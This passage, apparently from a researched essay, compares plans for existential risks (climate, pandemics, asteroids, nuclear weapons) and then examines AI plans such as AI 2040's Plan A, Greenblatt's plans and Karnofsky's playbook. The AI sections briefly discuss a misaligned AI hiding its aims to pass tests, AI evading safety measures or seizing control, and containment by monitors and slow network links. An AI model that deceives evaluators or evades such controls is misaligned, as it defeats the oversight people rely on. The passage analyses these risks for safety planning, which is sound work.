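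For detection, US health authorities collect samples from some arriving travellers, and a project that Esvelt helped to found sequences sewage from some American cities. These pilots are useful but fall far short of worldwide coverage. Far-UVC lamps are on sale but still rare. No treaty bans looking for new pandemic viruses. The World Health Organization's members adopted a broader pandemic agreement in May 2025, without the United States. They left the hardest question, how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex.

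### Climate change

The most detailed plan for any of the four risks is *Net Zero by 2050*, a 2021 roadmap from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. It describes how the world's energy system could stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by that year. The IEA worked backwards from that goal to set more than 400 milestones, most with dates. For example, 60% of new cars would be electric by 2030, sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end by 2035, and electricity generation would reach net zero worldwide by 2040.

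The order of the steps depends partly on how long machines last. Someone who buys a petrol car in 2034 may still be driving it in 2050, so sales have to stop long before emissions do. For the same reason, the IEA wanted governments to stop approving new coal power stations without carbon capture from 2021. That step failed almost immediately, as China alone approved around 100 gigawatts of new coal power in 2022.

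Other parts of the roadmap have gone well. The IEA wanted the world to be adding 630 gigawatts of solar power a year by 2030, and by 2024 the world was already adding about 600. Electric cars rose sharply to more than a fifth of new car sales that year, though this was still far from the 60% target. Most of the successes were in products that had become cheap enough for companies and households to buy for their own reasons.

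Total emissions have not started to fall. In the IEA's 2021 roadmap, they fall to about 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030. Energy-related emissions reached a record 37.8 billion tonnes in 2024, and the Global Carbon Project estimated another small rise in fossil fuel emissions for 2025.

In 2023, the IEA revised the roadmap, raising its figure for emissions in 2030 to 24 billion tonnes but keeping the goal of net zero by 2050. To reach that figure from their 2024 level, emissions would have to fall by about 7% every year, more than they fell in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world's economy. By late 2025, even the IEA's most ambitious scenario had warming exceeding 1.5°C for decades and peaking at about 1.65°C before falling.

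Revising a plan is sensible when costs and technologies change. The 2023 version also showed progress, as the share of the necessary reductions that depended on technologies not yet on the market had fallen from almost half to about 35%. But if the end date stays fixed while emissions keep rising, each revision has to include faster cuts. At some point, a planner needs to plan for missing the target, such as by removing more carbon dioxide later or preparing for greater warming. In 2023 the IEA did examine a case of delayed action, and found that the world might then have to remove about five billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the second half of the century.

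Researchers disagree about whether climate change belongs in a plan for existential risk. John Halstead, who reviewed the question at length in 2022, struggled to get his estimate of the risk of extinction from the direct effects of warming above one in 100,000. Ord's estimate is higher, at one in 1,000. In *Climate Endgame*, published the same year as Halstead's review, Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists have studied warming above 3°C too little to be confident. They were especially worried that famine, war and other crises could add to one another.

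Heat alone would leave large parts of the Earth habitable, so Halstead's case is stronger on extinction from heat than on collapse through war, a risk that nobody can reliably estimate. The IEA's roadmap would make sense under either view, because warming does great harm well short of an existential catastrophe. But a planner dividing a limited budget among existential risks would have to choose between the two views.

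### Comparing the four cases

None of these plans covers every existential risk, so the first row of the table shows how much of its own risk each plan covers.

| Requirement | Nuclear weapons | Asteroids | Pandemics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | NPT members, so not India, Pakistan or Israel | Asteroids well covered, comets poorly | Natural and deliberate outbreaks | Energy and industry, not farming or forests |
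| End state | No nuclear weapons | Survey complete and deflection ready | Nearly all infections preventable | Net zero emissions by 2050 |
| Tests of completion | Very few | Clear numbers | Possible for equipment, hard for delay | More than 400 milestones |
| Order | Mostly absent | Find, then deflect | Build everything in parallel | Dates, with reasons for many of them |
| Owner | Each nuclear power, for its own weapons | NASA and other named agencies | Nobody for the whole plan | Individual governments and companies |
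| Branches | None | Agreed warning thresholds | Later defences if earlier ones fail | Revisions and a case of delayed action |

The asteroid programme meets the most requirements and has the best results. A natural explanation is that a step-by-step plan works when people can measure progress, one body is responsible for the task, and no adversary adapts to what they do. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they haven't found, NASA does most of the work, and there is no adversary.

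Measurement alone isn't enough. Scientists measure emissions well, but the IEA can't order a government to close a coal power station. The pandemic plan is the clearest case for the third condition, especially when compared with smallpox eradication. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, counted cases country by country, and ended natural transmission ten years later. The virus had no animal host, and nobody was trying to bring it back. An attacker who can order different DNA is much harder to stop than smallpox was.

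However, requiring a single owner seems too strict. The United States and Russia were adversaries throughout New START, but both met its limits by the deadline in February 2018. Each could count the other's weapons in up to 18 inspections a year, and each had a reason to comply as long as the other did. Countries have also phased out about 99% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. No single body did the work, but manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and governments could restrict trade with countries that did not join.

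These cases suggest that it matters more whether each participant benefits from taking the next step and can see the others taking theirs. This would also explain why, under the same roadmap, the world built solar panels on schedule but kept approving coal power stations. New START also shows the weakness of such arrangements, since its limits ended when the two governments no longer agreed to extend them.

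Cost is another possible explanation. DART cost a little over $300 million, whereas the IEA's 2023 roadmap required about $4.5 trillion a year in clean energy investment by the early 2030s. A government can also carry out an asteroid plan without asking voters to change anything. Even with all three conditions in its favour, NASA missed the 2020 target because it had neither the telescope nor the money to build one in time. The polio campaign had clear measurements and strong international coordination, but it missed its 2000 target for eradication and was still running 25 years later.

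Within a single risk, some steps may meet these conditions when others don't. For pandemics, a health ministry can set a date for giving every ambulance worker and power station operator a good respirator, then count the respirators and test whether they fit. An attacker can't undo that work by ordering a different piece of DNA, but might get past DNA screening that way. Screening therefore needs a permanent team with a budget for finding new gaps, not a completion date after which the team would stop looking.

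## Plans for AI: chains of conditions, branches and playbooks

An AI system may learn to evade safety measures, and the companies and governments building AI are competing with one another. AI therefore lacks most of the conditions that helped astronomers carry out a plan for asteroids. People have still written detailed plans for reducing the risk from AI. Some are long sequences of steps, nearly all of which have to succeed. Others prepare for several possible situations, or collect actions that are worth taking whatever happens.

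### AI 2040: Plan A

The longest sequence is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a US non-profit, published in July 2026. (It is unrelated to Turchin's Plan A.) The organisation was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is the organisation's recommendation for avoiding both. Its six authors present it as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

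The United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it pays, as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the text. The table follows the summary by Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

| Year | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A transparency law passes but changes little | US Congress |
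| 2028 | AI becomes the biggest issue in the presidential election | American candidates and voters |
| 2029 | The two countries agree a deal, declare their AI chips and halt new training | The United States and China, then most other countries |
| 2030 | AI research restarts under shared rules | A consortium of countries |
| 2032–2033 | The US economy grows by about 50% in a year, and fees on chips and robots pay for a citizens' dividend | Companies and the US government |
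| 2034 | Each side can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails | The United States and China |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable | The consortium |
| 2040 | People hand more and more institutions over to AI, and work towards superintelligence resumes | Regulators and AI systems |

The deal in 2029 is the central step. Neither government trusts the other, so they start with the specialised chips that companies use to train large AI models, because chips can be counted. Owners of big data centres and chip factories declare their purchases and sales, analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other. Companies can still run the models they already have, but devices in the data centres check that nobody is training new ones.

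The records don't account for about 1% of the computing power sold. Investigators find half of that in data centres that show up on satellite images, and the governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo, one of the authors, compares the arrangement to the wartime planning between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact without fully trusting one another.

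Four principles govern research from 2030. Countries slow down whenever they need more time for safety. Developers publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly. Finally, people must be able to get rid of the new computing power if the deal collapses. China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

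By 2035, AI systems can do expert research, but people can still contain them. They work in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies monitor them. Their main task is alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want. Researchers hope to use them to build more trustworthy AIs, and then to have very large numbers of those work on aligning superintelligence.

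Alexander gives three reasons not to make the pause much longer. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI with them after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university laboratory might eventually be able to train one, and inspectors could not rule out that this was happening.

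Plan A meets more of the six requirements than any other AI plan discussed here. It has an end state, reasons for the order of its steps, and named governments for most of them. Its weakest point is the test for the last step, when people have to decide whether an AI is safe enough to trust with power. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo expects that a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so passing every test would be weak evidence that it was safe. The plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but Alexander's three reasons for hurrying would still apply and would get stronger every year.

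### What the United States could do instead

The authors also sketch four other choices for an American president in 2029. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety. In Plan C, the leading company uses some of its lead over its rivals for safety work. Plan D is to keep racing, and Plan S is to shut down frontier development indefinitely.

Lifland, another of the authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. Hamamoto reports his figures. Lifland is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D, but not in the exact figures. "Takeover" here means a misaligned AI seizing control from humans. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors.

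| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C with domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gave slightly higher odds, 5–20%, for Plan A "or something like it". He put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, compared with the 28% chance of takeover that Lifland's figure implies. The people who know the plan best therefore disagree by a factor of nearly two about how dangerous it is, though they may have been answering slightly different questions.

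The table can also help people decide what to work on. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 points, while moving it from D to C without new regulation would raise it by 0.15. By Lifland's estimates, working on Plan C is therefore better than working on Plan A only if shifting probability to C is more than about three times as easy. That might be true for an employee of a leading AI company, who can influence the company's managers but not the Chinese government.

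A president would choose one of these plans, and the choice could rule out others, so they are not fallbacks in Turchin's sense, with each one ready in case the last one fails. After a campaign of sabotage, for example, China would have little reason to let American inspectors into its data centres. Moving from Plan A to Plan S would be easier, because both need the same system for tracking chips.

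### Why the authors wrote a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that many proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. For example, "Beat China to advanced AI" doesn't specify what the United States would do the day after it won, with China perhaps a year behind. Making AI companies legally liable for harm may prevent some careless products, but it does little to help a company that suspects its best model is misaligned and knows that a Chinese rival is two months behind.

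Writing the story also changed the order of Plan A. The two countries were meant to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. But a reliable agreement turned out to need verification technology, much of which didn't exist, so Plan A gained a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. This is probably the best example of how a planner can find the right sequence without calculating anything, because the missing step became obvious once somebody had to describe the step after it.

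The method has drawbacks, which the authors acknowledge. A story follows one path and can't easily show which events are likely, and people tend to overestimate the chance of anything they have imagined in detail. Readers may also confuse what the authors want with what they merely expect. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of Plan A, made this complaint, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a review of the debate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

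A detailed story can still omit an important possibility. One reader of the announcement asked why the US government doesn't take over the AI companies in any of the scenarios, even though AI has become the main election issue and the companies are unpopular. If it did, nobody would need to persuade the companies to follow the deal, but one president would have much more power.

### Algorithms, chips and the collapse of the deal

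Plan A controls data centres much more tightly than ideas. An online commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this was a serious mistake, because researchers might discover and publish a learning method so efficient that people could build superintelligence on modest hardware. The rules on research transparency would help to spread it. The commenter wanted AI researchers to have security clearances and face criminal penalties for passing on advanced knowledge, as people who work on nuclear weapons do.

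Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. The consortium steers developers towards using more computing power instead of better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. The plan doesn't rely on openness alone to slow progress. According to another commenter, co-author Romeo Dean accepted on a podcast that regulation would have to produce most of the slowdown.

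The authors replied that a complete shutdown might even be better than Plan A, and that this was why they had included it as Plan S. Others in the discussion pointed out that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe, and that if only the American and Chinese governments had an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

The dispute depends largely on how much progress needs large computers. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic improvements work only at large scale. If so, controlling data centres would control most of the danger. But a single exception might defeat the plan, so the average matters less than whether superintelligence can be reached with little computing power, and nobody knows whether it can.

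Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises almost the opposite concern, that the plan allows too much computing power to build up. In the story, world computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5² = 25 times as fast as without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, so a year's progress might take less than a day.

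The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that a government would carry it out. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would probably lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that discourages an attack in a nuclear standoff would here discourage a government from enforcing the deal.

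Forethought tentatively prefers to start by freezing the supply of chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this turned out to be dangerous, but they would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of chips they had already allowed. This is a good argument for starting with the step that is easier to undo. However, better software is more likely to leak to secret projects, which is the danger that worried the commenter.

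Another proposal in the discussion was to dismantle the whole chip industry, including the machines that make the chips. Rebuilding it might take 10 to 20 years, so the end of the deal would be much less dangerous. One participant replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter far more, because nobody else would have many. Each version reduces one kind of cheating but makes another more rewarding, and the best choice depends on which kind inspectors would be more likely to detect.

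### The dates in Plan A

Plan A came out four months before METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In the story, nothing important happens until a new president takes office in January 2029, and without the deal, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030. If the three and a half years of progress from July 2026 to the beginning of 2030 took half as long, AI research would be fully automated by about April 2028, nine months before the new president took office.

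METR would not have been surprised by a speed between 1.3 and three times the historical rate, which would put the date between early 2029 and September 2027. These dates are probably somewhat too early, because the authors already expected AI to speed up research to some extent, and METR examined only one company. But the forecast mentioned earlier, by a team that includes Plan A authors Lifland and Halstead, puts this milestone most likely in 2027.

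The difference is serious for Plan A because some of the early steps can't go much faster. Alexander expects the verification technology to take one or two years to develop, and the plan needs a president who has just won an election about AI. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. This could begin sooner, and he expects it to slow both countries because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

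A plan could also use triggers instead of dates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether superintelligence is close. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he suggests that both sides of the debate agree in advance on signs that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic. People who think AI is overrated could accept because they expect the signs never to appear. Space agencies already use thresholds like this for asteroids. Mowshowitz replies that nobody could make such an agreement binding, and that AI developers have passed many supposed red lines with hardly a pause. Buterin's examples could also fail as warnings, since a misaligned AI could take control without first causing mass unemployment or a pandemic.

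### Plans that need many things to go right

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that a plan is fragile if it rests on many conditions that all have to hold. He applied this to the approach to AI safety that Google DeepMind published in April 2025, which he read as a chain of eight conditions. If each of eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

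0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43%.

The plan is more likely to fail than to succeed, even though each condition looks likely to hold. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance of success, each condition would need a nearly 99% chance of holding.

Alternatives have the opposite effect. If a planner has three independent routes to success and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

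1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, or 87.5%.

So three mediocre routes can be much better than one good chain. But if the routes succeed or fail together, the second and third add nothing, and the chance of success is still 50%. This could easily happen with AI. Researchers might question a model about its goals, have it check another model's work, and ask it to improve their safety methods, and all three would fail if the model was deceiving them.

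A chain is more likely to hold, however, if its conditions tend to hold or fail together. If all eight conditions did so, the plan would have a 90% chance instead of 43%. People often forget this when they multiply a long list of probabilities. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a chance of about 50%, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived the first few stages was much more likely to survive the rest than Silver had assumed.

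Google DeepMind's approach may not be a single chain. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah and colleagues rely on some general assumptions, for example that AI will not suddenly become far more capable without a large increase in computing power or research effort. But they describe two lines of defence against a misaligned AI. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work they could not check alone. They also monitor the model and restrict what it can do, to limit the harm if the training fails.

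Suppose four of the eight conditions belong to the first line of defence and four to the second. Each line has a 66% chance of holding (0.9⁴). If the lines are independent and only one has to hold, the chance of success is 88%, about double that of a single chain. Dickens's argument is therefore strongest against assumptions that both lines share. For example, if AI became much more capable without warning, developers might have neither an aligned model nor a monitor able to understand it.

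Plan A also depends on many conditions. The United States must choose it, China must accept, inspectors must find nearly all the chips, guards must contain the expert AIs, and the deal must last until somebody solves alignment. When Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first read the plan, he thought too many unlikely things had to go right. He then concluded that this was because the problem is hard, and that Plan A was still the best plan anyone had written.

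Greenblatt, another co-author, thinks the plan would still work even if it were carried out badly, because verification and transparency alone would achieve a good deal. If so, failing to move data centres to Mongolia would make the plan worse without ruining it. A planner should find out which few conditions the whole plan needs, such as being able to tell whether a country is secretly training a dangerous AI. It would be reasonable to spend much more on those than on the rest.

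### Planning for different amounts of political will

A planner can also prepare for the cases where the least likely condition doesn't hold, so that success doesn't depend on it. In October 2025, before *AI 2040*, Greenblatt published his own Plans A to D for the risk of misaligned AI. He sorted them by how much governments and companies are willing to do, which largely determines how much time there is for safety work.

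| Greenblatt's plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement largely ends the race | Around ten years |
| B | The US government makes its companies' lead over other countries a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company will spend its lead on safety, with little government help | A few months |
| D | The leading company does not take the risk very seriously, but a small group of employees does | Almost none |

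The right work differs in each case. With ten years, researchers could abandon a method of building AI that looked dangerous and try to develop another. With a few months, they would have to make the existing method safer. The small group in Plan D would have little computing power and could not delay a release, so it would need measures that are easy to carry out and that the rest of the company would tolerate, such as a monitor that hardly slows a model down.

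The lettered plans in *AI 2040* are similar to Greenblatt's but not identical. For example, its Plan B involves sabotaging China, while in Greenblatt's the government could also protect the lead in other ways, such as better security against theft. *AI 2040* asks a president to choose Plan A, whereas Greenblatt's version is more useful to researchers who can't choose the conditions and need something to do under any of them.

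Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sort the possibilities by what governments do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in 2025, they describe four scenarios:

- Countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it to halt development.
- The US government runs a national project to build superintelligence before anyone else.
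- Governments regulate lightly and leave development mainly to companies.
- Countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

They prefer the first and consider the other three too dangerous. Building the off switch does not commit anyone to a halt, so a government that thinks the risk is small could still agree to track chips and prepare the legal powers in case it changes its mind. The off switch is a sensible first step because it takes years to build and would be useless if countries started only after they saw a catastrophe coming.

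Both sets of plans suggest that actions that help in several branches should come before those that help in only one. Protecting a model from theft is useful in all of Greenblatt's plans, since a thief could ignore any safety measures the developer had promised. Chip tracking helps with an international agreement and a national project, but does little for a few worried employees. Negotiating over where to put Chinese data centres in Canada can wait until there is some sign of a deal.

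Branching plans still need a way to tell which branch the world is on. For example, a company's managers might promise to use their lead to work on safety, then refuse when a rival catches up. Researchers who had prepared only for Plan C would then be in Plan D with a few weeks left. The plans describe levels of political will clearly enough, but nobody has set thresholds for when to stop preparing for one plan and switch to another.

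### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky's 2023 essay drops the sequence altogether. His playbook has four kinds of action: alignment research, standards that limit dangerous AI and monitoring to enforce them, AI companies that are successful and careful, and security against model theft. He thinks each would reduce the risk somewhat even if the others went badly, and that more people working on any of them would help a little more.

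If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and each of the four actions would remove a tenth of whatever risk remains, all four together would lower the risk to 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33%. If two of them failed, the risk would still fall to about 41%. In a plan where survival depends on all four actions succeeding, each with a 50% chance, the chance of survival is about 6%, and it drops to zero if a single action fails.

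The playbook therefore depends on Karnofsky's premise that humanity could well survive by default. Aligning AI might be fairly easy, or companies might catch the worst problems in time through ordinary commercial caution. If the premise is right, partial measures are valuable because they might be just enough to prevent a narrow failure.

By October 2025, Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours that AI safety had changed completely since it mostly meant theorising or trying to persuade people to care. He said there were now many concrete projects with clear goals, for both technical and non-technical people. This suits a playbook well, because a newcomer can take on one project without waiting for anyone to approve the whole strategy. However, it doesn't show that the projects are enough or that they will be done in time.

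The commenter who wanted to restrict research put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the leading companies carry on roughly as they have. People who expect failure by default usually reject the assumption in Karnofsky's arithmetic that each action removes a fixed share of the risk. Under that assumption, the four actions would lower the risk from 98% to 64%, a bigger improvement than before. Pessimists think aligning superintelligence is so far beyond current methods that small improvements make almost no difference, just as extending a bridge from a third of the way across a river to halfway gets nobody to the other side.

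Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this position in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and go ahead anyway. He thinks pursuing Plan A might still produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown, which he believes has a chance of working.

Some of the playbook's actions could even do harm if Soares is right. A careful and successful AI company would set a good example for its competitors, but it would also make AI more capable and attract investment to the race. Readers can safely follow Karnofsky's list in any order only if they share his view of the default risk. Otherwise, they need at least one step, a halt, before most of the others become worthwhile.

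### What the AI plans assume about other risks

None of these plans covers all the main existential risks. Greenblatt and Karnofsky write mainly about misaligned AI, and Google DeepMind adds deliberate misuse of AI. Barnett and Scher include war and permanent dictatorship, but only as results of AI development. The usual assumption is that other risks will stay small until people have dealt with AI, and that a safe superintelligence could then help with the rest.

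Plan A at least considers how AI is connected to the risks from biological and nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo thinks governments can manage most misuse of AI by small groups, with biological weapons as the main exception because attackers may have an advantage over defenders. In the story, countries restrict rapid AI-driven growth to special zones that they all monitor, partly so that nobody can turn medical technology into a weapon. Around 2040, once people trust the AIs, they give the AIs control of the nuclear missiles so that no leader can launch an unprovoked attack.

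Alexander adds a point missing from the main text, that other dangers continue while countries wait, as in the delay model described earlier. He thinks this allows a delay of decades but not centuries. Ord's figures support this view, since they imply less than one percentage point of risk from everything except AI between 2030 and 2040, while Lifland estimates the benefit of Plan A over a race at 47 points.

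The comparison would be less favourable if the plan made war more likely. A government that wrongly suspected cheating might bomb its rival's data centres in Canada or Mongolia, and the rival might treat this as an act of war. Plan A also requires the United States and China to put much of their economies within easy reach of each other's weapons. Someone planning for nuclear war would want to examine that step closely before either country took it.

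Buterin would begin with technologies that make sense whether or not superintelligence is near, such as defences against pandemics, secure computer hardware and more reliable food supplies. Mowshowitz agrees that these are good things to do but thinks they would not be nearly enough if superintelligence arrived. A government that could not get China to negotiate could still start on these technologies immediately.

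## Whether there should be one plan, and who would carry it out

The people who wrote the AI plans have not agreed on any one of them, and many of their colleagues may not be following a plan. A newcomer to AI safety from the private sector spoke to about 30 people in the field and found no consensus on what the overall plan was. Many were doing impressive work without thinking much about how it fitted into a wider strategy. In an online forum post, the newcomer argued that the field should write one high-level plan, make it public and keep improving it. *History's grandest projects*, which looks for lessons in earlier large-scale strategies, also says there is no coherent grand strategy for the existential risks from AI.

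The newcomer drew on thirty conversations rather than a survey, and admitted to having searched only lightly for existing plans. The search turned up *A Narrow Path*, the three-phase proposal for preventing extinction from AI, which the newcomer would have been happy for the field to adopt as a first version. So the complaint was partly that the field had not united behind existing plans.

### The case for a central plan

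The newcomer's case comes down to three premises:

- People who work without a shared plan leave gaps and duplicate one another's work.
- A written plan makes the gaps and the duplication visible.
- Even a flawed plan is worth publishing, because critics will improve it.

The newcomer looked for gaps by asking whether AI would be safe if a given project succeeded completely. If researchers learned how to control a misaligned superintelligence, somebody would still have to make every developer use the method, and the researchers would have no power to do that. If the United States and China agreed to stop racing, somebody would have to enforce the agreement and deal with all the other countries. The newcomer concluded that the field was neglecting enforcement, and that people would notice this if they wrote down the whole sequence of steps.

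Avoiding duplication is a weaker reason for having a plan. Suppose two foundations can each pay for one project. The best project would cut a risk by 1 percentage point, but a second grant to it would add only 0.2 points. Another project would cut the risk by 0.8 points. The foundations would cut the risk by 1.8 points if they funded different projects, but by only 1.2 if they both funded the best one. A shared list of grants would be enough to avoid this waste, because each foundation only needs to know what the other is funding. But the list wouldn't include tasks that nobody has started, and to find those, somebody has to work out what the finished job would require.

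The newcomer's own draft is a fair test of whether criticism helps. It proposed solving four problems (misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and then enforcing the solutions worldwide. The newcomer soon saw that inspectors might fail to recognise dangerous training by its energy use, because the computing power needed to train a given model falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the same training would need less than half a percent of the original computing power after five years. Someone who had never written down the enforcement step might not have noticed this problem.

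But finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a better plan. Nobody can test two proposals for superintelligence by trying one and seeing whether it works, so critics may replace a bad step with one that merely sounds better. Some people may also start carrying out the flawed version. The newcomer wanted critics to propose a better alternative where they could, and otherwise to add their objections to a list of problems while the plan stayed in place. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but if a critic showed that a step was likely to start a war, people should drop it even without a replacement.

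These reasons apply only partly to existential risk as a whole. In AI safety, the pieces depend on one another, since a control method achieves little if developers don't use it. But an asteroid survey is just as useful whether or not companies screen orders for DNA. Astronomers and virologists are also unlikely to duplicate each other's work. They may, however, miss what lies between their fields, such as food reserves that would help after several kinds of disaster, or an asteroid deflection system that somebody could misuse as a weapon. A plan for all the risks would be most useful for covering these gaps, and it could leave much of the rest to separate plans.

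### Research on strategy

In a more general argument written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson called for more strategy research, which they define as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. It sits between research on values, which settles what the goal should be, and research on tactics. How to divide money among the existential risks is a question of strategy, while how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments is one of tactics. They argue that people who skip strategy research still rely on a strategy, but it stays unstated and nobody checks it.

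They list what people would know if they had a clear strategy:

- who the relevant actors are;
- which actions are available;
- how the future might develop from those actions;
- which sequences of actions are good;
- how to set priorities among plans;
- that they haven't missed any important considerations.

They judged that the field had only a basic understanding of each. This helps explain why the lists of risks never became an ordered plan. Convergence Analysis' *Four components of strategy research* defines a strategy as a combination of coordinated actions in a particular sequence. Nobody can choose that sequence well without knowing most of the other things on the list.

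Rozendal and colleagues expect progress at each level to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the questions are vague and hard to separate, speeds up as each answer leads to clearer questions, and slows again when only the hardest remain. A field should therefore shift its effort gradually from values to strategy, then to tactics and action, while keeping some people at every level. They thought existential risk was still at the stage where extra strategy research was most valuable. Acting too soon could also backfire, because governments might take the risks less seriously if campaigners approached the wrong officials, or the right ones in the wrong way.

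They acknowledge that strategy research takes time to produce useful results. The sooner a dangerous event is likely, the better it is to act on the best available guess. They were unsure when advanced AI would arrive and were reluctant to assume it would be soon. Forecasters now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, so the same reasoning favours acting on AI with existing strategies. It still supports more strategy research on risks that will last for decades. Convergence Analysis has instead moved towards AI strategy, which LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* described as its focus by 2023.

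Some readers doubted that this kind of research could produce much. One was pessimistic about outsiders at their desks asking in the abstract how to allocate resources among the risks, and thought strategy research without data or tactical knowledge had already produced most of what it could. A member of the Convergence team agreed that some data was essential but thought a small amount would help a lot. GCRI's experience supports the sceptical reader, since it seems to have finished only its narrower studies.

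Publishing a strategy also has risks. A commenter on the article by Rozendal and colleagues thought a good public strategy would probably reveal dangerous information and a bad one would cause confusion. Rozendal replied that this was far too strong, and pointed to useful public work on AI strategy that had done no obvious harm. As a compromise, the newcomer proposed publishing the main steps but keeping sensitive details private, such as how inspectors would detect hidden chips. This would work for most of a plan, though outside critics couldn't correct errors in the private details.

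### Specialists, early commitment and new discoveries

One reader of the forum contributor's draft plan for human survival thought specialists in each risk would make better plans, and the record so far supports this. The asteroid programme came from people who knew what telescopes could see, and the pandemic plan came from Esvelt, a biologist. A central planner would probably have done worse at both. But specialists have less reason to notice effects outside their field. An engineer designing a system to cool the planet may not know how likely a nuclear war is to interrupt it. The same reader sensibly suggested that specialists write the detailed plans and then look together for goals they share.

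Agreeing on a plan too early could also exclude the approach that works. Suppose 100 researchers can choose among five approaches, exactly one of which will work. The favourite has a 40% chance of being the right one, and the other four have 15% each. If 20 people are enough to develop an approach, the researchers should divide equally among all five, which guarantees success. If they all join the favourite, their chance is only 40%. But if an approach needs 50 people, they can develop only two and have at best a 55% chance. If it needs 60, they should all work on the favourite, because dividing equally would guarantee failure.

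So the danger of committing early depends on how much effort each approach needs. A few people can explore a new idea in alignment research, so it makes sense to try many. A worldwide system for tracking chips needs nearly every major government, and five half-built systems would be of little use. The newcomer answered that if variety is best, the plan should call for variety, perhaps for two years, before people concentrate on whatever has worked. This is a good answer if the plan includes the review at the end of the two years. Otherwise, "let everyone try what they like" would count as a plan, and there would be no disagreement left about whether to have one.

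A single discovery can also turn a good step into a bad one. Bostrom calls such an idea a crucial consideration, which Rozendal and colleagues explain as one that radically changes how much a high-level subgoal is worth. Their examples include the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. A complete plan written before then would have left out what Ord now considers the two largest sources of danger. Sagan and Ostro's point about asteroids is another example, because a system for deflecting them seemed purely protective until somebody considered that others might misuse it.

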